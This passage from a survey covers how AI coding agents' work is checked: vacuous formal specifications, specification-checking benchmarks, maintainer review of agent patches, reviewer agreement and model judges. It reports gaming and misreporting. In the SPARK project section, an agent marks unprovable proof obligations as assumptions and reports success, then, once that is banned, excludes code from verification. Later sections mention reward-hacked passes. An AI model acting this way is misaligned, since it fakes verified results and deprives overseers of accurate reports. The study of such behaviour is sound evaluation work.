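VCG produced 1,316 VeriContest programs that were verified and passed the hidden tests. Only 535 of them (40.7%) passed the benchmark's full set of checks, which includes Post2Exe and a comparison of preconditions. The other 781 failed at least one check despite passing every hidden test, which suggests the models often described a task less accurately than they solved it.

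### An empty list that met the specification

The vericoding benchmark has a task very close to the customer-number function from earlier: sort a list and remove duplicates. Its Lean specification requires the result to be in order and also requires, for every number *x*, that

*x* is in the result if and only if (*x* is in the input and *x* occurs exactly once in the result).

Bursuc and colleagues report that a model answered with a function that always returns an empty list, and Lean accepted the proof. If the result is empty, the left side is false for every *x*, and so is the right side, because every number occurs zero times in the result. Two false statements are equivalent, so the condition holds.

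The specification permits any ordered selection of distinct numbers from the input, such as [1, 3] for the input [3, 1, 3, 2]. To fix it, the writer would have to move the counting condition out of the equivalence and set two separate requirements, that *x* is in the result if and only if it is in the input, and that no number occurs more than once in the result.

It would be unfair to call this answer cheating, because vericoding tasks give the model no English description. Apart from the faulty statement, the model had only a worked example to work from, left as a comment in the task file. The example gave the correct output, and running it would have exposed the error.

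Another specification in the benchmark covers convolution, an operation that combines two lists of numbers. The specification constrains only the length of the result, so a list of zeros of the right length would pass.

To estimate how common faulty specifications are, Bursuc and colleagues inspected five successful solutions from each source in each language. Roughly 9% of the specifications were too weak, and another 15% were poorly translated from a different language. Weak specifications are easier to satisfy, so they are probably more common in this sample of successes than in the whole benchmark.

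The sorting task comes from CLEVER, a collection of 161 Lean problems. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026), an audit of CLEVER, reports that earlier researchers had checked its specifications against automatically generated test cases and flagged 18 specifications (11.2%), 16 of them because their postconditions were too permissive. CLEVER asks models to write a specification that matches the one it provides, so a model that correctly understood one of these tasks could lose credit.

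### How to test a specification

*VerusEval* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied 13,716 attempts by language models to write specifications and proofs for 762 Rust functions. Verus accepted about half of them, and 7,081 of the accepted attempts were suitable for further checks.

One function returns the shortest list in a collection. The model's specification required the result to be as short as the shortest list but did not require it to come from the collection. If the collection contains [1, 2] and [3], the specification permits [9].

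VerusEval looks for mistakes in the specification. It first checks whether the specification is vacuous by using Verus to try to prove that no input satisfies the precondition, or that every possible output satisfies the postcondition. It then runs the specification on examples of correct outputs, which the specification should accept, and of wrong outputs and invalid inputs, which it should reject.

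The last check is a logical comparison with a reference specification. Let *P* and *Q* be the model's precondition and postcondition, and *P*₀ and *Q*₀ the reference's. The two specifications are equivalent if Verus can prove all four of these implications:

*P*₀ ⇒ *P*, *P* ⇒ *P*₀, *Q* ⇒ *Q*₀, *Q*₀ ⇒ *Q*.

The model's postcondition *Q* does not imply the reference postcondition *Q*₀ for the shortest list, because [9] satisfies *Q* but not *Q*₀. Comparing the postconditions covers every input, not just the examples someone chose.

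Only 42.3% of the accepted specifications passed all three checks. Testing against the examples alone ruled out 23.6%. Of the specifications that passed every example, Verus proved that 63.2% were equivalent to the reference.

If the references are right, between about 24% and 58% of the accepted specifications were faulty. About 24% were flagged because they had a failed example or were provably vacuous. For the other 55% of flagged specifications, the only evidence was that Verus had failed to prove an implication. A prover can fail on a true statement, so these specifications may be correct. The models included GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick, so current ones may do better.

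Ranking systems by acceptance rate can favor those that write vacuous specifications. With GPT-4o, the AutoVerus workflow had 77.0% of its attempts accepted and the StarVerus workflow had 73.4%. But Verus proved that 12.6% of AutoVerus's postconditions would hold for any output, compared with 0.4% of StarVerus's. AutoVerus was built to write proofs for specifications that people supply, and the researchers had adapted it to write the specifications too, so these results are better evidence that acceptance rates can mislead than that AutoVerus is a poor tool.

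Wang and colleagues made 943 small changes to specifications already proved equivalent to their references, to see which changes the examples would miss. The examples detected 81.8% of them. One missed change deleted the requirement that *N* be positive from a precondition that also required a list to have length *N*. This allowed *N* = 0, but every invalid input in the examples also had a list of the wrong length, so the altered specification still rejected them all. Each invalid input should therefore break only one requirement.

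Both the examples and the logical comparison depend on the reference, which may be faulty. Wang and colleagues picked out 61 suspicious references, and reviewers found likely defects in 36. This rate does not apply to the other 701, which nobody reviewed.

One defective reference, for a function that finds the smallest number in an array, left out the requirement that the result be in the array, much like the vacuous specification for the maximum. Verus had accepted 11 specifications for this function, from five models. All 11 included the requirement, and the comparison had flagged them all. After the researchers repaired the reference, 10 of the 11 were equivalent to it. When several models disagree with a reference in the same way, an evaluator should check the reference before marking their specifications wrong.

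Other benchmarks try to do without a formal reference. According to Wang and colleagues, Verus-SpecGym runs a model's specification on official programming contest tests and adversarial cases. Mistakes in a reference specification therefore can't affect its results, but it can't check behaviour that none of its cases exercise. *VeriEquivBench* (Zeng, 2026) replaces matching against a reference with a formally computed equivalence score on 2,389 algorithmic problems.

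### Three problems behind 49,280 completed proofs

*The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) gives the fullest account of these checks working together. It describes how coding agents at the German company secunet built cryptographic libraries, network protocols and a messaging client in SPARK. The agents, first GPT-5.5 in Codex and then mainly Opus 4.8 in Claude Code, wrote all the code, specifications and proofs. A human supervisor gave general direction and reviewed the results.

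SPARK's verification tool, GNATprove, breaks the claims about a program into small statements called proof obligations. It proved all 49,280, including 5,039 for a data structure that a person had written. For a few components, such as the AES encryption code, the obligations included full functional correctness, meaning that the code computes what a mathematical model specifies. For most of the others, they covered only run-time errors, such as reading outside an array or using a variable before it has a value. Two components had no such errors but still computed the wrong thing.

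The first was FrodoKEM, a method for agreeing on secret keys that is meant to resist quantum computers. The agent's encoder packed two bits into each number, which is correct only for the smallest of FrodoKEM's several sizes. It passed the official test vectors, which are inputs with published correct outputs, for that size but failed them for the larger ones.

The second was SSH, a protocol for secure connections. Its standard derives each key by hashing several values in a fixed order, starting with a shared secret, *K*, and then a value called *H*. The agent swapped *H* with the value after it. The opening handshake still succeeded because it depends only on *H*, but the first encrypted message failed when the program connected to OpenSSH, an independent implementation. If the agent's program had connected only to a copy of itself, both sides would have made the same swap and the test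 would have passed.

The proof obligations for FrodoKEM did not state what the encoder should compute. Philipp calls the encoder a case of "a correct proof of a wrong specification", though "missing" would be more exact than "wrong". A fuller specification might have caught the fault, but the agent could also have written its two-bit misreading into the specification and then proved that the code matched it. Philipp therefore says the main job for humans is to compare the specification with the published standard.

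A third problem came from the proofs. While working on ML-KEM, another method for agreeing on keys, the agent could not prove some obligations. It marked them as assumptions, which GNATprove accepts without proof, and reported success. Human reviewers caught this. The agent's instructions then banned the practice, but the agent began excluding code from verification in many places instead. An automatic ban on exclusions would not work, because some code, such as the part that handles network connections, has to stay outside SPARK.

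| Problem | Why GNATprove raised no objection | What caught it |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder wrong for larger sizes | No obligation stated the correct encoding | Official test vectors |
| Two values swapped in key derivation | No obligation stated the order in the standard | Connection to OpenSSH |
| Obligations assumed instead of proved | GNATprove accepts declared assumptions | Human review |

Cryptographic code can also compute the right answer but leak a secret through the time it takes to run. GNATprove does not model timing, so the agents had to pass separate timing tests for several components.

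Philipp's paper is an experience report on one project. It describes faults that at least one check caught, so it can't show how many escaped them all, and it doesn't measure how often each check finds faults. The checks were not interchangeable, since the test vectors could not have revealed the hidden assumptions and the SSH fault could be found only with an independent program. Proof also took much less human time. FrodoKEM took about six hours of supervision, compared with roughly six weeks for a junior developer on a comparable implementation and proof. If this single comparison is at all typical, checking specifications will become a larger share of the work.

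### Asking a model whether the theorems are right

Most software has no official test vectors or independent implementation to compare against. When an agent writes its own theorems about an ordinary Python function, an evaluator needs some other way to decide whether they are the right theorems to prove. *Judge the Spec, Not the Proof* (2026) argues that a judge should make this decision, because Lean already checks the proofs.

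*VeriBench* (Miranda, Daruru and colleagues, 2026) uses a model judge in this way. The benchmark now has 884 tasks, up from the 153 that Amrollahi and colleagues used. In each task, an agent receives a Python file and must write a Lean file with an implementation, tests, theorems and proofs. The judge compares the agent's theorems with those in a reference file that people have reviewed.

The launch page for Stanford Trustworthy AI Research's *VeriBench* gives an example of what the judge should look for. A function copies data from a source to a destination and must fail if the source is too long. A theorem that merely restates what the function returns would not capture this requirement. The important theorem states that if the copy succeeds, the source was no longer than the destination. Even this theorem is not enough, because a function that always fails would satisfy it.

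An earlier design applied the reference theorems directly to the agent's code, but it rejected correct work when the agent used different names or data types. A model judge can accept correct work despite such differences.

VeriBench combines its measurements in a conjunctive score, which stays low if any part is weak. Let *C* be the share of files that compile, *P* the share of the agent's theorems that it proved, and *T* the judge's average rating of how well the theorems match the reference, from 0 to 1. The agent's skill score is their geometric mean,

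(*C* × *P* × *T*)^(1/3).

For Codex with GPT-5.4, the geometric mean of the three scores is (1.000 × 0.237 × 0.102)^(1/3) = 0.289. An ordinary average would be 0.446, because the perfect compilation score would make up for the two low scores. An agent that proves only vacuous theorems scores close to zero, and one that deletes its hardest theorems to raise *P* risks lowering *T*.

| System | Skill score | Matches reference (*T*) | Proved (*P*) | Compiles (*C*) |
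|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 0.289 | 0.102 | 23.7% | 100% |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 0.224 | 0.098 | 11.4% | 100% |
| Single call to Sonnet 4.6 | 0.209 | 0.105 | 28.2% | 31.0% |
| Leanstral v2 | 0.103 | 0.058 | 6.5% | 29.2% |

A five-part version of the score also includes two measures of the reference files' quality. Codex scores 0.417 on this version, but it is less useful for comparing agents because better reference files would raise every agent's score.

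The published scores are less strict than the formula suggests because Miranda and colleagues average each part over all tasks before multiplying. If an agent proves a vacuous theorem in one task and states the right theorem without proving it in another, each task should score 0. But the averages are *C* = 1, *P* = 0.5 and *T* = 0.5, which give a score of 0.63. The released data also include scores calculated task by task, which avoid this problem.

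The judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, rates each pair of files three times from 0 to 10, and VeriBench uses the middle rating. Miranda and colleagues have not shown how closely these ratings agree with people's. They tested a different judge, GPT-5.3-Codex with its own scoring instructions, against labels from five human raters. The linear correlation was 0.61, so the judge's scores accounted for about 37% of the variance in the human ones. The rank correlation, which measures how closely the judge's ordering of the files matched people's, was considerably lower, at only about 0.38.

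A conference abstract by Miranda and colleagues reports a higher correlation, 0.70, for a 452-task version of VeriBench. According to the fuller paper, the files needed to reproduce that result are not available, so 0.61 is the better figure to cite. Even 0.61 is only indirect evidence about Sonnet, which may also favour the two systems in the table that run on the same model.

An agent's theorems may get low ratings for matching the reference without being poor. The judge looks for equivalence, so an agent may lose credit for a true and useful theorem that the reference doesn't contain. The reference files are also unfinished. Only about 57% of their theorems have complete proofs, and some of the rest could be false. The ratings are good evidence that agents and human curators write different theorems, but weaker evidence of how much worse the agents' theorems are.

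When two specifications use the same names and types, a verifier can compare them more strictly than a model judge can. In VerusEval, a model judge gave the accepted specifications an average of 0.78 out of 1 for consistency with the reference, while Verus proved only 47% of them equivalent to it. Wang and colleagues never flagged a specification on the judge's opinion alone.

### Does proof only move the uncertainty?

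Keles's objection to calling software "formally verified" without naming the property applies to the HumanEval result. Dafny verified 99.1% of the programs, but for most of them the verified properties had almost nothing to do with the answers.

A sceptic could argue that proof merely moves the uncertainty from the code to the specification, since people still have to test and review the specification. *Judge the Spec, Not the Proof* accepts that people and judges remain necessary and says that formal proof "relocates them".

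Reviewing the specification instead of the code can be worthwhile because the specification is often much shorter. The two conditions for a maximum stay the same however long or heavily optimised the implementation becomes. A specification can also be reused. Once someone repairs the sorting specification that allowed an empty list, no later submission can pass by returning one, whereas a new test would rule out that answer only for the inputs it tries. A narrow guarantee also remains true when other parts of the program are wrong. The proof that the SSH code never reads outside an array still held despite the swapped values.

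Like proofs, tests depend on someone having stated the request correctly, as the broken tasks in SWE-Bench Pro illustrate.

Proof is weaker evidence when one agent writes both the specification and the code, since the same misunderstanding can enter both. Philipp warns of a similar problem when an agent writes tests for its own code. The remedy is information that the agent did not produce. Philipp suggests that standards bodies publish machine-readable specifications, in which case GNATprove would have been unable to prove the SSH code with its swapped values. For an ordinary feature request, the only independent source may be the person who made the request.

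## What do human reviewers catch, and how far do they agree?

The maintainers of an open-source project decide which pull requests to merge, and they look at much more than the tests. METR (2026), a research nonprofit that measures the abilities of AI systems, asked four maintainers to review patches that agents had written for SWE-bench Verified tasks. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests, even after METR allowed for inconsistency in their decisions.

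### Four maintainers and 296 patches

The patches covered 95 tasks from three Python projects. Two of the maintainers work on scikit-learn, one on the documentation generator Sphinx and one on the testing tool pytest. Five models wrote the patches, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers reviewed 265 patches that had passed the benchmark's tests and, as a side check, 31 that had failed.

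The reviewers worked on GitHub, as they normally would, in a private copy of the project restored to its state at the time of the issue. The usual automatic checks could not run there, so METR told them that the patches had passed a test-based grader. They accepted each patch or requested changes, gave a main reason for any refusal, and estimated how close the patch was to being mergeable.

METR did not tell the maintainers who had written each patch. They may sometimes have guessed, since the human-written patches are in the projects' public history and models have recognisable habits. It is unclear how much a guess would have affected their judgement. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 239 practitioners in which 61.1% said they required more evidence before approving AI-written code. But it also describes an experiment by Singh and colleagues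 in which 385 developers decided whether to accept a revision labelled as human or AI work, and the label had no statistically supported effect.

Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (*Same Scrutiny, More Time*, 2026) tracked the eyes of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed human-written code, some of it falsely labelled as a model's. The participants looked at the falsely labelled code for up to 60% longer, but their eye movements showed no sign that they read it more thoroughly.

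The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged years earlier, and accepted only 68%. They rated about 85% as at least four-fifths of the way to being mergeable, so many of the rejections were probably over details. METR attributes the rejections partly to subjective judgment. A project's standards may also have changed since it merged the patch.

To allow for this, METR divides each agent's merge rate by 0.68, so a merge rate of 34% becomes 50%. After this adjustment, the agents' merge rates averaged 24 percentage points below their test scores, compared with 35 points before it. The five agents attempted about 475 tasks in total and passed the tests on 56% of them, so with the unadjusted gap, maintainers would have merged about 21%. That is about 38% of the patches that passed the tests, or 56% after the adjustment.

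The adjustment is uncertain because it depends on only 47 patches. The 95% confidence interval for the human baseline runs from about 54% to 80%, which would put the adjusted figure between 48% and 70%. METR's error bars don't include this uncertainty. Still, the maintainers accepted human patches far more often than agents' patches that had passed the same tests.

The adjusted gap was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. One person reviewed all the pytest patches, so the larger gap there could come from agents doing worse on pytest or from a stricter reviewer. METR split the scikit-learn patches between two scikit-learn maintainers rather than having both review the same ones, so the study doesn't directly measure agreement between reviewers.

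### Broken function and poor quality

METR distinguishes three main reasons for refusing a patch: it did not resolve the issue, it broke other code, or its quality was too low. Patches refused for the first two reasons are plainly false acceptances by the tests. A patch refused for clumsy code may still do exactly what the issue asked, and a user who only wants the bug fixed might be happy with it.

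The mix of reasons for rejection varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more patches whose core function was wrong. Maintainers accepted barely more patches from Claude Opus 4 than from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many attempts that would previously have failed the tests now fell short only on code quality, an improvement that can't be seen from the merge rate alone. GPT-5 was substantially weaker on quality than the Anthropic models.

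METR's *Research Update* (2025), an earlier and much smaller comparison, gives a fuller list of faults. An agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects and passed the maintainers' tests in 38% of runs. METR staff reviewed 15 of the agent's patches, four of which had passed the tests, and judged that none could be merged as it stood.

| Fault | Patches that failed the tests (11) | Patches that passed the tests (4) |
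|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation missing or wrong | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or typing problems | 73% | 75% |
| Other quality problems | 64% | 50% |

Only one of the four patches that passed had a fault in its core function, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to make these four mergeable, about a third of the time the original tasks took. Both projects are mature and have high standards, so other projects might have accepted the same patches. In the 2026 study, METR asked the maintainers to ignore missing tests, so missing tests cannot explain the refusals there.

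A serious objection to both studies is that the agents could not respond to review comments. Human contributors rarely get everything right in a first draft, and OpenAI notes that issues and pull requests often developed through long exchanges between maintainers and contributors. METR accepts the objection and does not claim that agents are incapable of producing mergeable work. It thinks better prompting could fix many of the quality problems. Its merge rates apply to first drafts from models released by late 2025, and newer models may do better. But the lack of revision does not explain why the tests passed the patches with broken functionality.

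METR also assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests. In a side check of 27 tasks, it found valid patches among the failures on only one, but it had not chosen the tasks at random. OpenAI later found overly strict tests in SWE-bench Verified, so the agents probably received too little credit under this assumption.

Human reviewers also accept work they should have rejected. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) tested 30 merged performance fixes written by agents. Eighteen delivered the expected improvement, while nine brought no significant gain or made things worse. In 17 of 28 cases, the tests submitted with the fix also passed on the old code, so passing them gave the reviewer no evidence that the fix worked.

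### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure of agreement between two reviewers is raw agreement, *p*ₒ, the share of items to which they give the same label. It can be misleading when one label is much more common than the others. For example, two reviewers who each label a random 95% of runs "legitimate" will agree on about 90% of them.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. For each label, multiply the share of items to which the first reviewer gives it by the share to which the second does. The sum of these products is *p*ₑ, the agreement expected by chance. Then

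κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ).

Kappa is 1 if the reviewers always agree and 0 if they agree no more often than chance would predict.

A study from the data company Scale AI shows how far the two measures can diverge. For Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, two of the authors independently labelled 39 trajectories that had passed their benchmark's checks. Each pass was either legitimate or unearned. They agreed on 34 of the 39 (87.2%), but kappa was only 0.25. One annotator was the harsher in every disagreement. Together, the published figures imply this table:

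| | Lenient annotator: unearned | Lenient annotator: legitimate |
|---|---|---|
| Strict annotator: unearned | 33 | 5 |
| Strict annotator: legitimate | 0 | 1 |

The strict annotator called 38 passes unearned and the lenient one 33. Chance agreement is therefore

*p*ₑ = (38/39 × 33/39) + (1/39 × 6/39) = 0.828,

and kappa is

κ = (0.8718 − 0.8284) / (1 − 0.8284) = 0.25.

Chance alone would produce agreement on about 83% of the trajectories, so there was little room to do better than chance. If the two labels had been equally common, the same 87.2% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.74.

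Kappa is also very unstable with so few legitimate passes. It would have risen to 0.46 if the strict annotator had called one more of the disputed passes legitimate, and fallen to 0 if that annotator had called the only pass agreed to be legitimate unearned.

This weakness is well known. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026), which analyses conversations with an AI agent, reports a prevalence-adjusted kappa (PABAK) for its rarest labels. With two labels, PABAK is 2*p*ₒ − 1, where *p*ₒ is the raw agreement. This sets chance agreement at 50% however often the reviewers used each label. PABAK therefore only rescales the raw agreement, so its much higher value for the Scale AI sample, 0.74, adds no new information.

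The table is more informative than any of these numbers. The annotators agreed on 33 unearned passes, but of the six passes that at least one of them considered legitimate, they agreed on only one. The sample is reasonable evidence that they could agree on what an unearned pass looks like, but it provides almost no evidence about legitimate passes because it contains so few.

The annotators also used a three-way version that split unearned passes into reward hacking, in which the agent exploits the grading, and other cases. They agreed less often, on 31 trajectories (79.5%), but kappa rose to 0.54 because splitting the most common label reduced chance agreement to about 55%. The choice of labels can therefore make the same reviewers look better or worse when a study reports only kappa or only raw agreement.

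### Narrow questions get more consistent answers

How far reviewers agree depends heavily on the question. In *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026), two authors independently labelled 105 items. For some, they judged whether the task description or the repository settled what a particular test condition required, and for the others, whether a patch that had passed was correct. Kappa was 0.89 for the first task and 0.86 for the second. Each item concerned a single condition or patch, and the annotators had the relevant material in front of them.

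Whole trajectories are harder to judge. In *CUA-SWE* (2026), two reviewers annotated 32 runs in which agents worked on software with a graphical interface. They agreed every time on whether the agent had looked at the relevant behaviour on screen. They agreed less on whether it had interpreted that behaviour and diagnosed the fault, partly because they could not always distinguish "did not happen" from "cannot tell". The record of a run shows only part of the agent's reasoning, so reading it more carefully would not resolve every such case.

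Experts also disagree about which code-review comments are valuable. *CR-Bench-v2* (2026) asked three experts to sort 60 comments into real bugs, valid suggestions and noise. Each pair of experts gave the same label to between 48% and 75% of the comments. If they had used the three labels equally often, they would have agreed on 33% by chance.

Clearer instructions can help reviewers agree. In *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues, 2026), two people classified the reasons why projects had not merged agents' pull requests. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.55 on the first 50 pull requests. After they discussed their disagreements and refined the categories, it was 0.91 on a set of 100 that included the original 50. Because they had already discussed those 50, the second figure probably overstates how well two new annotators would agree.

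Reviewers can also agree and still be wrong, since the same instructions can lead them to make the same mistake. OpenAI's two reviews of SWE-Bench Pro each used several judgments per task but reached different totals.

### Tired reviewers and long records

Most studies of review fatigue concern pull requests, which are usually much shorter than full trajectories, but the workload is a problem even there. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and surveyed 2,590 for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*. Of those who answered the relevant questions, 56% found review more mentally draining than before AI-assisted coding, while 24% disagreed. 47% said changes were too large at least half the time, and 35% said they reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted at least that often. These are developers' own impressions,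 and people who find review frustrating may have been more likely to answer.

Records of actual reviews suggest the same thing, although their meaning is disputed. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' pull requests over about seven months. From the first tenth of their reviews to the last, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4% and comments on specific lines fell by 22%. Approval of human-written pull requests in the same projects declined over roughly the same period, so reviewers had not become more lenient in general.

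Yu and colleagues consider habituation the best explanation: reviewers got used to approving agents' work and stopped inspecting it closely. They argue that reviewers who had learned to trust better code would still have commented as much. That seems doubtful, because better code gives reviewers less to comment on. They did not measure code quality, so their results could reflect either complacency or a sensible response to improving agents.

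The decline extends beyond agents' work. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that in open-source AI projects, human comments per thousand lines had fallen by June 2026 to 36% of their early-2024 level on AI-assisted pull requests and to 46% on others. Reviewers may be paying less attention, but the measure also falls if they write the same number of comments on longer changes.

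Length and complexity probably make reviewers less accurate than knowing that an agent wrote the code does. In Singh and colleagues' experiment, developers accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was more complex. An evaluator who gives reviewers hundreds of long trajectories should expect them to become less strict, and can check for this by including runs with known faults at different points in the review.

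Reviewers also differ in what they know. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 40% of developers reported seeing subtly incorrect code more often than before, and 26% less often. One interviewee described an AI-written fix that solved the intended problem but broke the way nearly all users viewed their mail. The team noticed only after merging the change. A hired annotator who has never worked on the project would have been even less likely to foresee this. Specialists on the project are better able to catch such faults, but there are few of them and they have their own work to do.

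Human review takes a lot of time. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human-written code. In *How Code is Evaluated in Benchmarks*, pakodas reports that the maintainers who helped build the FrontierCode benchmark spent over 40 hours on each of its 150 tasks. That comes to at least 6,000 hours, but the resulting tests and scoring criteria can be reused for later agents. Reviewers who read trajectories have to read new ones for every new agent. Scale AI's two annotators read 39 of the 3,810 trajectories in their study, about 1%.

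Giving reviewers a model's comments may not help them find severe issues or save them time. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) describes a controlled study in which model-written reviews led expert developers to find more minor issues, but not to find more severe ones or finish sooner. Newman and colleagues similarly found that developers who used AI for review had no less difficulty keeping up, although most of them believed it had made their reviews faster and better. Heavier workloads may have led those developers to use AI in the first place.

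Differences in strictness are easier to correct than fatigue. If both reviewers label a shared sample, an evaluator can see whether one is consistently harsher, as in the Scale AI study, and have a third person settle the disputed cases. The evaluator should report the reviewers' agreement from before they discuss those cases, because their judgments are no longer independent afterward.

### Questions that remain with people

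A person still has to decide whether a specification is the right one. *AuXSpec* (2026) reviewed 300 formally specified programming problems and found errors in 14 specifications. For nine of them, someone had proved a theorem against the wrong statement before human reviewers found the error. The proofs did not reveal the errors because the program used to check the specification had the same mistake. Reviewers missed two of the 14, which were found only when an attempted proof failed. People and provers caught different errors, much as they did in Philipp's SPARK project.

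Maintainers also have to decide whether they want a change at all. Ehsani and colleagues examined 600 agent-written pull requests that projects had not merged. Of these, 142 duplicated another pull request, and 24 proposed features the maintainers did not want. Only 34 had an incorrect or incomplete implementation, although another 99 failed the project's automatic checks. One maintainer wrote that a submission "doesn't look like it belongs in our repo". *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) describes a technically correct performance change that maintainers closed because it did not address the delays that mattered.

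A program could find many of the duplicates, but it could not determine whether maintainers are willing to support a new feature for years, since that depends on their plans and time. Maintainers could get a model's opinion, but they would still have to support the feature themselves.

Merge records are therefore a poor substitute for asking reviewers what they thought. In the sample from Ehsani and colleagues, 228 pull requests were closed without any meaningful human attention. *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* (2026) found no clear feedback on 67.9% of the rejected pull requests it examined. In another sample of 353, *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) traced only 35.7% of rejections to a visible technical failure. An evaluator who counted every closed pull request as bad code would blame agents for duplicated work, abandoned projects and changes of plan.

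Reviewers seem to be moving towards these questions. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 71% of developers agreed that their reviews now focus more on matters such as design and intent, and 56% said they put more effort into checking that a change addresses the right problem.

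## When can a model judge be trusted?

Evaluators use model judges mainly because expert review is slow. In *Agent-as-a-Judge* (Zhuge, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), three experts spent a total of 86.5 hours grading the work of three coding agents on 55 tasks. A judge built from a language model graded the same work in about two hours for $31. Published figures for how often such judges are right range from barely above 50% to over 90%, depending on the question and on what the judge can inspect.

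### Four forms of judging

One of the 55 tasks asks an agent to write a script that hides text in images, following the instructions in a blog post. The agent must save the images at 1080p, and some must contain the word "FUTURE". An evaluator could ask a model to judge the result in several ways.

The simplest verdict a model judge can give is a single score, such as 7 out of 10. A score doesn't show which part of the work failed, and judges may disagree about what a 7 means. In a pairwise comparison, the judge sees two agents' work and picks the better one, so it needs no fixed scale. But the winner may still be poor, and the choice can depend on whose work the judge reads first or which company made the agent. Explyt's developers checked their own judges for these biases.

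A rubric, which Yu (2025) calls checklist evaluation in *When AIs Judge AIs*, divides the task into separate items. For the image task, these are a working script, the right resolution and the hidden word. The judge answers yes or no to each, so a reader can see where the agent lost points. The evaluator has to decide how to score items that depend on others, since there can be no images without a script. The experts found that one agent, OpenHands, met 42.9% of all requirements when each was counted separately, but 28.7% when a requirement counted only if the agent had also met those it depended on.

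Finally, the judge can be an agent with tools. It can then, for example, open an image file and read its dimensions instead of relying on the other agent's claim that the resolution is right. These forms are easy to combine, and a judge with tools often works through a rubric.

*Bias in the Loop*, a 2026 audit of model judges in software engineering, reports that earlier studies found judges' decisions to be sensitive to the choice of model, the format of the task and the wording of the prompt. A judge's measured accuracy therefore applies only to the set-up that was tested, and may change if the prompt changes.

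### The 2024 agent judge and a misreported result

Zhuge and colleagues built a judge that could map a project's files, find the ones a requirement referred to, read them, and extract relevant passages from the trajectory. None of its components ran the code. On OpenHands' work, a version that could only answer questions agreed with the experts on 65% of requirements. Agreement rose to 76% when the judge could also map the project, then to 82% when it could read files, and to 90% when it could locate the right ones. Adding a memory of earlier verdicts made the judge worse, because one mistake led to others.

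Yu's survey reports that this judge differed from the human majority only 0.3% of the time, while a plain model judge disagreed 31% of the time. Those figures are not rates of disagreement. They are the gaps, for OpenHands alone, between the share of requirements that each judge considered met and the share that the experts did. The published percentages also allow a calculation of kappa, which corrects agreement for chance:

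| Judge of OpenHands' work | Requirements judged met (experts: 42.9%) | Agreement per requirement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain judge, no trajectory | 11.5% | 60.4% | 0.11 |
| Agent judge, no trajectory | 42.6% | 90.4% | 0.80 |
| Plain judge, with trajectory | 43.2% | 70.8% | 0.40 |
| Agent judge, with trajectory | 43.4% | 90.2% | 0.80 |

When given the trajectory, the plain judge disagreed with the experts on about 107 of the 365 requirements. Its total was off by only one because it was too lenient almost exactly as often as it was too harsh. An evaluator who compared only the totals would have considered it nearly perfect.

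The agent judge's real rate of disagreement with the experts' consensus on OpenHands, just under 10%, was still impressive. Before discussing their verdicts, the individual experts had agreed with that consensus on 78% to 90% of the requirements. The judge did less well on another agent, GPT-Pilot. Without access to the trajectory, it agreed with the consensus on 84% of requirements, while the best expert agreed on 91%. The projects were also small, with at most a few hundred lines of code, and many of the requirements were things a reader can look up, such as whether a file exists in a certain folder.

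Later work confirms that tools help judges but reports lower scores. *AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on 516 agent runs from web search, file and database work, and office programs. Judges with tools could explore the state the agent had left behind. The paper scored judges by F1, which combines the share of a judge's passes that were deserved with the share of successful runs that it passed. Tools raised GPT-5 mini's F1 from 59 to 72 out of 100 and DeepSeek V3.2's from 64 to 77. The best judge without tools, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 75, so using a stronger model can partly make up for not having tools.

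An F1 of 72 is only five points above what a judge would score by passing every run, if half the runs were successful. Allowing the judge more steps improved its verdicts, but asking it to reason harder did not reliably do so. This suggests that its errors came more from too little evidence than from too little reasoning.

### What the judge could not see

*OpenComputer* (Wei, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared a model judge with a coded verifier. The benchmark has 1,000 tasks in 33 desktop programs, including browsers, spreadsheets and development tools, so it tests general computer use, not only coding. For each program, a verifier reads the program's internal state, for example by querying its database or parsing a saved file. Human annotators graded 120 completed runs. The verifier agreed with the annotators on 113 of them, and the model judge agreed on 95.

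The judge first used the record of the agent's reasoning and actions to choose the steps most likely to contain evidence, then examined screenshots from those steps and could request more. But some mistakes are hard to see in a screenshot. An agent may type two values into one spreadsheet cell instead of two neighbouring cells, or format the wrong selection. A field in a collapsed panel may not be visible at all. In tasks that use a terminal, the decisive line may have scrolled out of view, so the judge has to guess what it contained. The verifier instead reads the cell, field or output file directly.

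The two were much closer on individual checklist items, where the verifier had 97.3% agreement and the judge had 92.2%. A task has about seven items on average, and one wrong item can reverse the task's verdict, so a 5-point gap per item grew to 15 points per task.

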